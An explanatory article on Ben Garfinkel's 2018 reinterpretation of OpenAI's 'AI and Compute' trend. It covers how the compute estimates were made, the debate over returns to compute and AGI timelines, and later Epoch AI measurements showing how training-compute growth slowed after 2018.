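# Ben Garfinkel's "Reinterpreting 'AI and Compute'" and the growth of AI training compute since 2018

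## OpenAI's 2018 finding and how people read it

In December 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short essay called *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* as a guest post on AI Impacts, a website that collects research on the future of AI. Seven months earlier OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, had reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year, far faster than computers were improving. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable AI was near, but Garfinkel replied that the same data could as easily support the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is over how much each increase in computing power improves AI's capabilities, and how long the increases can continue.

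### Training compute and doubling times

The systems OpenAI measured are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, works out how far the output is from the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and each repetition takes many additions and multiplications. Each of these operations is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, however fast they are performed, so a slow machine running for a year can use as much compute as a fast one running for a week.

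OpenAI reported these totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time.

A quantity that grows by a steady percentage has a constant doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, it doubles about 3.5 times a year, growing about 11.5-fold. With a doubling time of two years, a common figure for Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips), it grows only 1.4-fold a year.

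### How OpenAI made the estimate

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published a blog post titled *AI and compute*. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

Early reports give a doubling time of 3.5 months rather than 3.4 because OpenAI originally wrote 3.5. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves that wording, along with the fitted line's more exact value of 3.43 months. The difference is slight, since doubling every 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth a year and doubling every 3.5 months means 10.8-fold. The original wording also gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise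 over the same period.

The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots fifteen systems. It begins with AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs far better than any earlier program. The systems at the top are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in 2017. Few developers had published their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it in two ways.

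Where a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted operations. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication paired with an addition, so the count doubles. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each number, and this brings the cost to three times that of the forward pass alone. The training set held 1.2 million images and the network went through it 90 times:

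1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The factors as printed multiply to slightly more, 4.9 × 10^17; the total is OpenAI's.)

Where the detail was missing, they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time and an assumed utilisation, meaning the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. They usually took 33%, from their own experience. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s:

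2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gives both estimates for five of the systems, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chips × time × utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image classification | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
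| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4, well within the factor of 2 to 3 that Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for. Some other estimates are less certain. For Google's Neural Machine Translation, they had details of a research version, but the production version had trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data with a tenth as many passes through it, which implies 10 to 100 times the compute. They multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of that range, so the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

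Errors of this size barely change the trend. A 300,000-fold rise is slightly more than 18 doublings (2^18 is 262,144). At 3.4 months each, they take about 62 months, which fits the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 320,000 to 340,000 times AlexNet. If that figure were wrong by a factor of three, the total would change by 1.6 doublings and the doubling time by about 0.3 months.

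The choice of systems is a bigger worry. Amodei and Hernandez picked only fifteen results, choosing ones that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published information. The two that used the most compute are closely related programs from one laboratory. The fast growth does not depend on those two, though. Neural Machine Translation used 79 petaflop/s-days in 2016, some 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier, which again works out to a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

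The chart also leaves out important work that needed little compute. OpenAI acknowledged this and listed several examples separately, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. Training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero.

### Why compute grew, and how long OpenAI expected it to last

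Better chips explain only part of the rise. OpenAI attributed most of it to the number of chips, because researchers kept working out how to run more of them at once and were prepared to bear the cost. Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four eras on this basis. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained neural networks on GPUs, the graphics chips that later became standard. From 2012 to 2014, most large training runs used one to eight GPUs, for totals of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 GPUs, for totals of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but spreading the training data over more chips brought diminishing returns.

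New techniques loosened that limit in 2016 and 2017. Researchers learned to process far more examples before each adjustment of the network. They also used expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, and architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design. The search that OpenAI counted trained 12,800 networks. Faster connections between chips also helped, as did Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks.

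Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years, given enough economic incentive, and they warned against feeling sure that it would stop soon. They expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips, and physics to limit the efficiency of each one. But they believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world hardware budget was about $1 trillion a year. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models rather than train new ones, so they had many chips they could switch to training. Many startups were also building AI chips.

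In 2019 OpenAI added data going back to the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. Training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law, and only then began doubling every 3.4 months. The older figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten. In a podcast interview, *#78* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Hernandez attributed the change to AlexNet, which persuaded people that neural networks were worth investing in. Compute was also the easiest input to increase quickly. Training a new researcher takes years, but plenty of chips were already in use for other purposes, many of them in gaming machines.

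If this account is right and growth came mainly from moving existing chips and money into AI, some of that growth was catching up and would eventually end.

### What readers concluded

OpenAI's own leaders made the most prominent use of the trend. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, compared it in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) to smartphone battery life growing in six years from one day to 800 years. The next day, 26 June 2018, he appeared at a US House of Representatives hearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

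In one section of his written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he relied mainly on the compute trend to explain why AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected. AI systems, he argued, need algorithms, data and compute. Newer systems could learn from plentiful unlabelled text, or could use compute to generate their own data, as when a program plays against itself or practises in a simulation. Because compute was growing so fast, he argued, both data and compute were becoming less of a bottleneck. He expected substantial yearly increases in compute for at least five more years. He did not say whether that would be enough for AGI or whether it would take some further breakthrough. "We don't know the answer to this question yet," he wrote, and he advised against confidence in either direction.

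He went further in person. Carey quotes him telling the hearing that OpenAI expected the trend itself to continue for five years on proven hardware technology. At a 3.5-month doubling time, that would mean another increase of about 145,000-fold. The abstract of his September conference keynote, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (2018), links the same doubling time to the question of how to plan for AGI. In November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made a stronger claim. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he told an audience that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." He showed a chart of the compute growth alongside a list of what neural networks had achieved.

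Outside OpenAI, some readers drew a similar inference without the hedges. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's first reaction, which was that since Moore's law had brought personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, a trend more than five times as fast ought to bring huge advances very soon. This inference depends heavily on a step from compute to capability that OpenAI's data cannot support alone, because the chart measures only the compute that went into the systems. Amodei and Hernandez had written that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many existing domains, but they had not measured by how much. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that the work had not shown whether compute mattered more than algorithms or data, only that it deserved attention and was easy to measure.

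Twelve days after OpenAI's post, the blogger Filip Piekniewski argued in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) that its chart, meant to show how well deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) scales, "indicates the exact opposite." He wrote that image classifiers had stopped improving much by the time they used 100 times AlexNet's compute. He added that the largest totals belonged to game-playing programs, which spent much of their compute simulating games to learn from, something that few real-world problems allow. His point about games is fair, since such programs do occupy the top of the chart. His point about images is weaker, because error on ImageNet, the standard test, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016, according to figures that Synced reports from Sutskever's talk. So little error remained that the test could not show large further gains.

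Garfinkel wrote his post in response to the optimistic reading. He cited OpenAI's call to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities" and Brockman's use of the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. He thought it was "pretty common" to treat the data as a reason to expect extremely capable systems sooner. Garfinkel rounded the doubling time to three months, which would mean 16-fold growth a year instead of 11.5-fold, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

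## Garfinkel's argument and the replies to it

Garfinkel's post is only a few paragraphs long, and much of its reasoning is in the footnotes. Danny Hernandez of OpenAI and Ryan Carey commented on a draft, and Garfinkel revised the published text slightly in February 2019.

Garfinkel argues that if readers thought, before they saw OpenAI's numbers, that compute was growing much more slowly than it was, they were probably wrong about two other things. They had overestimated the returns to compute, meaning how much capability AI gains from each doubling of training compute, because the progress they had seen took far more compute than they realised. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, because a quantity that grows tenfold a year reaches any limit much sooner than one that grows 1.4-fold. For the limits, he relies on Carey, who expected the trend to meet physical and financial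 barriers within the decade.

Garfinkel then borrows OpenAI's assumption that rising compute is one of the main drivers of AI progress. He concludes that, unless the status quo changes in some major way, progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced at that point than people expected. He regards this pessimistic reading as "something like the default one", though he accepts there may be good reasons to reject it. His claim is about how one set of data should change people's expectations, and he doesn't say that AGI is far away. He thinks many readers had moved their expectations in the wrong direction, or at least too quickly.

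### What lower returns change

A made-up scale makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose that AI improved by 100 points over the period OpenAI studied, and that all of the improvement came from compute. Someone who assumed a two-year doubling time would have thought that compute had grown sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings. It had actually grown 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings. The same 100 points therefore have to be spread over many more doublings:

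100 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 36 points per doubling

100 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 5.5 points per doubling

The return per doubling is about 6.5 times lower than this person thought. The size of the correction depends on the doubling time the person had assumed. If it was the 18 months that AI Impacts quotes from OpenAI's original wording, the person would have believed that compute had doubled 3.6 times, and the return would be about five times lower than they thought.

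This correction alone doesn't change the forecast, though. Over the next period of equal length, someone with the old belief expects 2.8 doublings worth 36 points each, or 100 points. Someone better informed who expects the fast growth to continue predicts 18.2 doublings worth 5.5 points each, also 100 points. The first person underestimates how many doublings occurred and overestimates the progress from each, but these errors cancel because both people extrapolate from the same observed progress. Garfinkel's argument for a slowdown therefore depends on his claim that the growth can't last.

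Lower returns matter once there is a limit. Suppose that compute can grow another thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it becomes too expensive to continue at the same pace:

| | Two-year doubling, as people assumed | 3.4-month doubling, as OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings over the period studied | 2.8 | 18.2 |
| Points per doubling | 36 | 5.5 |
| Points over the next such period, if growth continues | 100 | 100 |
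| Time until compute has grown another thousandfold | 20 years | 2.8 years |
| Points gained by then | 360 | 55 |

On the corrected belief, progress continues at its present speed for less than three years, rather than the 20 years implied by the old belief, and adds only 55 points. If compute then goes back to doubling every two years, progress falls from 100 points per period to about 15. Garfinkel warns about this combination, in which progress slows early and at a disappointing level.

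The example exaggerates his case by attributing all progress to compute, which he treats as only one of the main drivers. If better algorithms and more data had produced half of the 100 points, and went on improving at the same rate, the same fall in compute growth would slow progress to about 58 points per period. But algorithms might slow down too. OpenAI described compute as often complementary to algorithmic advances, and researchers who need large experiments to discover or test a method will find fewer methods if they can't run those experiments.

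The example also assumes that every doubling of compute produces the same gain, which OpenAI's data can't confirm or rule out. If later doublings produce larger gains, for instance because some abilities appear only in large models, the past average is a poor predictor of the next few years. If they produce smaller gains, even the 100-point forecast is too high. OpenAI acknowledged that massive compute sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms", which would be a case of low returns.

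### The comparison with other sciences

Garfinkel calls his reading the default because of how people react to similar trends elsewhere. Research spending and other inputs are rising quickly in many scientific fields, and as far as he knows, observers nearly always treat this as a reason to worry about future progress. He thinks anyone who wants to treat AI differently should have "clearly articulated and compelling reasons".

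His main example is "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that progress in developing new drugs has only held steady while research spending has grown exponentially and drug-discovery technology has become much more powerful. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which gives similarly pessimistic accounts of other fields, including agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing.

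The drug example works like the calculation above. If companies develop the same number of drugs each year while their spending keeps doubling, each drug costs more than the last, but each doubling still yields as many drugs as the one before. The industry can maintain this pace as long as it can keep doubling its spending. If AI has also advanced at a steady rate while compute grew tenfold a year, it is in the same position, except that its spending is growing much faster.

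The natural reply is that AI progress seemed to speed up after 2012, when compute started growing faster, as one would expect if the extra compute was contributing to it. But acceleration alone doesn't take AI out of the pessimistic class. Compute went from doubling every two years to doubling every 3.4 months, about seven times as often. For each doubling to produce as much progress as before, progress would have had to become about seven times faster too. If it became only three times faster, observers would have seen a boom, but each doubling would have produced less than half as much progress as it used to.

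Semiconductors illustrate the same difficulty. Chips improved exponentially for decades, yet they are on Garfinkel's list because maintaining that pace took more and more research. Output can grow quickly even as returns fall, if inputs grow faster still.

In 2018 nobody had a general scale of AI capability, so it is hard to say whether AI sped up enough. Even results on a single test are ambiguous. Error on ImageNet fell from 26% to 3.1% in five years, or about three halvings, which looks like steady exponential improvement. Measured in percentage points, however, progress must slow as the error approaches zero. The comparison with other sciences is a reasonable starting point, but it can't establish that returns in AI were low.

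There are also differences that favour AI. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so AI developers had far more room to raise their spending than the drug industry, whose research was already expensive. AI might also eventually do research itself, whereas a new drug seldom helps anyone find the next one.

Garfinkel discussed this second possibility in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He described work by growth economists on what happens when people are no longer the bottleneck in research and technological progress feeds directly back into itself. He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change in the world would at some point increase radically, as it has over the past few hundred years, but he called the estimate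 "very non-robust". If this happened, he thought there was a less than 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less. Such a feedback loop would be one of the major changes to the status quo that his 2018 argument explicitly set aside.

### Whose compute matters

In his last footnote, Garfinkel points out that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects. The data are clearly relevant if AI progress depends mainly on what the team with the fewest limits on compute can build. But progress may depend more on how much compute a typical talented researcher can use, or the amounts available to different groups may be a poor guide to progress. In either case, he writes, the data seem to imply "relatively little about future progress."

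OpenAI counted the compute that went into a single model because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. But its own appendix of important results that used little compute gives some support to the other view. The 2014 paper that introduced GANs, pairs of networks that learn to generate realistic images by competing with each other, used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, about as much as AlexNet. The paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, used less than 0.0007. AlexNet had needed only two graphics cards, so many researchers could run experiments of this size.

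Both views can be partly right. Researchers can develop methods in small experiments and then use large training runs to turn those methods into the strongest systems. If so, the growth in OpenAI's chart helps a lot in predicting when impressive systems will appear, but much less in predicting how quickly researchers will find new ideas.

The caveat weakens Garfinkel's argument as well as the one he was criticising. If progress depended on typical researchers, and their compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, then people who assumed slow growth had not overestimated the returns, and progress would not slow much when the largest projects ran out of money. OpenAI saw a gap opening between rich and ordinary research groups. In its 2019 update, it suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because growing compute needs were making some kinds of work more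 expensive.

### The argument from a compute threshold

So far the argument has assumed that people judge how far away AGI is by how fast AI has been improving. Garfinkel's longest footnote considers another approach, which is to ask how much compute a system would need to match the human brain. He thinks that a case for optimism along these lines would have three parts:

- (a) estimate the minimum compute needed to produce a system that can do what the human brain does, using evidence unrelated to the current returns to compute;
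- (b) predict that this much compute will become available before growth hits its limits;
- (c) argue that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large portion of what people can do.

The condition in (a) is essential because someone who estimated the threshold from recent progress would have to raise it after learning how much compute that progress had used, and Garfinkel's original argument would then apply. An estimate based on the brain does not change when OpenAI publishes its data, so faster growth means reaching the threshold earlier, perhaps in five years instead of ten, to use Garfinkel's example.

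Garfinkel thought it "very difficult" to make all three parts convincing together. Part (a) is hard to support because estimates of the brain's computing power, which Carey's post surveys, differ enormously. Part (b) depends mostly on how high the limit is, and the speed of growth is little evidence of that. Faster growth reaches the threshold sooner if the threshold lies below the limit, but otherwise it just stalls sooner. Part (c) assumes that researchers already have suitable algorithms or will find them easily once they have the compute. OpenAI's chart contains no evidence about this.

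Garfinkel returned to this argument in the 2020 interview. He told Lempel and colleagues that some people believe AI progress depends mostly on having enough computing power. They estimate how much the brain uses, notice that the largest training runs are not far from that amount, and conclude that AI that can do everything people can must be close. Since existing systems fell well short of this, they infer that a sudden jump must be ahead. Garfinkel said that the argument had "a few, maybe wonky steps" that he didn't really understand. He preferred to rely on the general pattern that technology improves fairly continuously, and he put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, a number he called somewhat made up.

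He also admitted that he had seen no thorough written case for a jump, and that some people thought it was unfair of him to discount arguments for that reason. Their complaint is fair, because the lack of a write-up is a reason to be uncertain about an argument but only a weak reason to think it false.

Garfinkel adds that even if the threshold argument were sound, the OpenAI data alone would not make "near-term AGI" much more probable. They would only change how soon it would come if it came. Whether this is true depends on what "near-term" means. Suppose someone gives the threshold argument a 20% chance of being right, and the data move its predicted date from ten years away to five. The probability that AGI arrives this way within fifteen years stays at 20%, but the probability that it does so within seven years rises from almost nothing to about 20%, which is a large change for anyone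 deciding how urgently to prepare.

### The reply on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum post whose author had first expected huge advances from OpenAI's trend also contains a direct reply to Garfinkel. Written in March 2019, it expresses the disagreement as a rough equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

"Algorithms" here means how effectively a system turns compute into ability. OpenAI's data showed that compute was larger than people had thought, so their estimate of either capability or algorithms has to change. The post's author had at first raised the estimate of capability, reasoning that systems with so much compute behind them must be better than they looked. Garfinkel instead keeps the estimate of capability and lowers the one for algorithms. The dispute is about how accurately people can judge what AI systems can do. Garfinkel is right if they judge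 it well, but if they judge it poorly, part of the adjustment can be a higher estimate of capability. The author concedes that lowering the estimate of algorithms is probably the right default and claims only some leeway to raise the estimate of capability as well.

Taken literally, the equation implies that if compute grew 300,000-fold when people had assumed sevenfold, algorithms would have to be about 43,000 times less effective than had been thought. Measuring compute growth in doublings instead gives a factor of 6.5 from the same data. The post offers the equation only as a loose guide, but the size of the correction still depends on how capability relates to compute.

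The author's case for optimism also compares AI with animals. By a rough count of cortical neurons, AlphaZero matched a blackbird, so future systems should become more impressive as they approach the human level. One commenter replied that a blackbird seems vastly more capable than AlphaZero, because it acts in the real world rather than in a game with limited moves, can't practise millions of times, and appears to solve some problems without blind trial and error. The author also preferred the blackbird, but thought that training a network is more like evolution than like one animal's life, since training and evolution both involve a huge number of blind trials. The comparison still supports Garfinkel more than the author, because if AlphaZero had as much compute as a blackbird and could do less with it, its algorithms were worse.

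The post's stronger reply is a version of the threshold argument. Its author accepted that compute could keep growing at the old rate for only about two and a half more years, but expected it to pass plausible estimates of the brain's compute before then. The time limit relies on spending limits from Carey's work. The author preferred lower brain estimates than the ones Carey cites, arguing that those are for simulating a physical brain, not for the useful computation it performs. Once compute passed the brain's level, the author wrote, the field would have to wait for algorithmic advances, and existing techniques might be unable to learn generally in complex environments. This gives up part (c) of the argument as Garfinkel had set it out. Passing the threshold would remove one obstacle to AGI, but it would not show when the others would be overcome.

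The most useful contribution came from another commenter, who asked which forecasts Garfinkel's argument applies to. The commenter wanted to know whether the author would agree with Garfinkel if a known level of performance, such as mastering a set of Atari games from a small amount of practice, corresponded to human-level AI. The author said yes, provided that people already knew roughly where AI stood on that measure, and how fast it was advancing, before OpenAI published its data. But the author doubted that anyone could find such a measure and thought that most people judged AI by how impressive the major papers seemed.

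The commenter disagreed with that description of researchers. For example, Uber had reported that its Go-Explore program achieved a very high score on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, yet many researchers were unimpressed because of the assumptions its method relied on. The commenter thought researchers' intuitions about progress were a weak version of the missing measure and should be trusted more than forecasts based on compute alone. If researchers had been extrapolating from the progress they could see, without knowing how fast compute was growing, one should move their predicted dates for advanced AI later.

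This narrows Garfinkel's argument considerably. It applies to people who assumed that the AI progress they had seen came from ordinary improvements in hardware and expected it to continue, though the commenter did not know how many forecasters did so. It is not a reason to change a forecast that already took the growth of compute into account, as those from OpenAI's researchers presumably did by the time they published. If a forecast is based on reaching a threshold, faster growth in compute brings the date closer, provided the threshold is within reach.

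## Measurements of compute growth since 2018

Garfinkel based his claim that the growth could not last on Carey's July 2018 calculation of when the largest training runs would cost more than anyone could pay. Carey's rough guess was that AlphaGo Zero, the largest run up to then, cost $10 million including preliminary runs. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at the rate Google charged the public for its chips, but he thought the chips cost Google about a tenth of that.

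Costs would rise almost as fast as compute. With a 3.5-month doubling time, compute grew tenfold in slightly less than a year. The price of computation fell tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, but only every 12 years on the recent one. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula contains a small slip. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his end dates forward by three to six months.) He then asked how much anyone might spend on a single run:

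| Who pays | Most they could spend | Reason | Years until the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | Roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 5 to 6 |
| The US government, if new chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | Same | 8 to 10 |

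The trend therefore had to end between early 2022 and 2028. These dates were upper limits, and Carey noted that the trend might end sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. He called Brockman's forecast of five more years a "bold prediction", because by the end of that period companies would already have stopped keeping up with the trend and the government could sustain it for only about another year.

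Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it stopped. His main milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the length of a childhood. The median of the estimates he used was 10^18 FLOP per second, which over 18 years comes to

10^18 × 18 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

The milestone requires about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's training compute, and the trend would reach it by about early 2022. But estimates of the brain's compute requirements ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the milestone under the lowest estimate, while under the highest, funding would run out before the trend reached it.

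Two other milestones required more compute. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or nearly 300 years of play at an hour a game. The trend would need another 14 months to reach enough compute to simulate a brain for that long. Simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems would remain out of reach for decades. Carey made the childhood milestone conditional on the AI having a learning algorithm about as efficient as the brain's.

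### What larger datasets found

OpenAI had fitted its trend to fifteen systems. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to early 2022. They chose systems that had more than 1,000 citations, advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were put to important use. They estimated compute using the same methods as OpenAI, counted only the final training run, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against time. They found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, with a 95% range of 4.9 to 6.7 months. That is 4.3-fold growth a year, compared with OpenAI's 11.5-fold.

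The two results conflict less than they seem to. When Sevilla and colleagues used only the years that OpenAI had studied, they got nearly the same answer:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 months |

Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part, which is possible because the two trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, some twenty times lower. The drop came from a change in the mix of systems, not from a cut of that size in developers' compute, and it makes a single line through all the years less steep.

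Sevilla and colleagues think there were two trends. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few rich companies began training models with about 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Compute for ordinary models doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. Compute for the large models doubled every 3.0 months at first, then every 8.7 months. On this account, OpenAI mistook a one-off jump from ordinary to very large budgets for steady growth. The distinction is shaky because the researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and because the 3.0-month figure is based on seven systems.

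By May 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that counts the 2022 paper as its own work, had three times as many estimates as that paper. Training compute for all notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch also measured growth for frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their growth slowed between late 2016 and mid-2019, most likely around 2018, and then averaged about 4.2-fold a year (90% range 3.6 to 4.9), which means compute doubled every 5.8 months.

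This estimate leaves out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master, which both used far more compute than anything else of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3-fold a year, because the fitted line rises steeply to reach them and then has less far to rise to the models of 2024. Epoch excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unusual in modern AI. That makes sense for forecasting language models. But OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure is the ratio of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to AlexNet's, so a test of whether OpenAI's trend continued has to include AlphaGo Zero.

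The training compute of language models grew faster for a while. For notable language models, it rose 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but Epoch AI attributes much of this to catching up from a low start. The largest language models reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, tracks a narrower group, the five largest language models at each point. It gives the same rate for the whole period since 2020, equivalent to a doubling every 5.2 months.

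### The 2018 trend and the actual record

AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. If the record had gone on doubling every 3.4 months until July 2025, a span of 93 months, it would have doubled about 27 times and grown some 170 million-fold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI brought out in mid-2025. The table compares it and three earlier language models with the extended trend:

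| Model | Date | Estimated FLOP | FLOP on the 3.4-month trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 300-fold |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 5,000-fold |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^29 | 11,000-fold |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Mid-2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | About 50,000-fold |

The conclusion would hold even if any of these estimates were off by a factor of two or three. No one could have paid for the trend to continue, either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a run 50,000 times larger would have cost about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's yearly economic output.

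Carey and Garfinkel were right that this pace could not last, but it ended much earlier than Carey's limits required. The record for training compute did not double in the two years and seven months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, whereas at the old pace it would have grown more than 500-fold. The spending limit Carey had in mind can't have caused the slowdown, because Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, less than he thought AlphaGo Zero had cost.

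They suggest several other causes, including tight budgets, secrecy, the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, and the difficulty of splitting a large model across many chips. The shortage came too late to explain most of the pause. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with what existing hardware could support, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it, whereas going beyond about 10^22 FLOP took large dedicated clusters and better chips. This fits the idea that part of the growth OpenAI had measured came from researchers catching up with the available hardware.

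After GPT-3, growth resumed at a fairly predictable rate. Epoch AI checked this by extending GPT-3's compute at 4-fold and 5-fold a year. This gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra's, and Epoch's estimates for the actual models fall inside both ranges. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute record rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sixfold rise. Carey had suggested that growth might slow to the pace of Moore's law once the fast trend ended, but seven years later it hadn't.

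Brockman's forecast was also only partly accurate. The trend he described to Congress implied a 145,000-fold increase by mid-2023, but GPT-4 used only about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In his written evidence, he predicted substantial increases each year, which was much closer.

The childhood milestone also arrived late. Carey had expected a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in three and a half years, but it took about seven for Grok 4 to come close. The delay made a run of that size much cheaper. On Carey's assumptions, it would have cost roughly $5 billion to $18 billion in early 2022, about 10 to 37 times the estimate for Grok 4. Grok 4's closeness to the milestone means little in itself, because estimates of the brain's computing needs differ by a factor of hundreds of billions.

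### What kept compute growing

Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into three parts. In a typical year, developers of frontier models used 1.7 times as many chips as the year before and trained for 1.5 times as long, on chips 1.4 times as fast. These multiply to about 3.6-fold growth a year. The directly measured rate is 4.2-fold, and Epoch attributes the gap to not knowing all three numbers for every model. Developers may also have made slightly better use of each chip, but they have published enough information to check this for only 22 models.

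Training costs have grown more slowly than Carey projected. He expected them to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, or five- to eightfold a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting energy and the share of the hardware's price used up in the final training run. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continued. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year. It also shows that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold in about six years, which is within the range Carey assumed.

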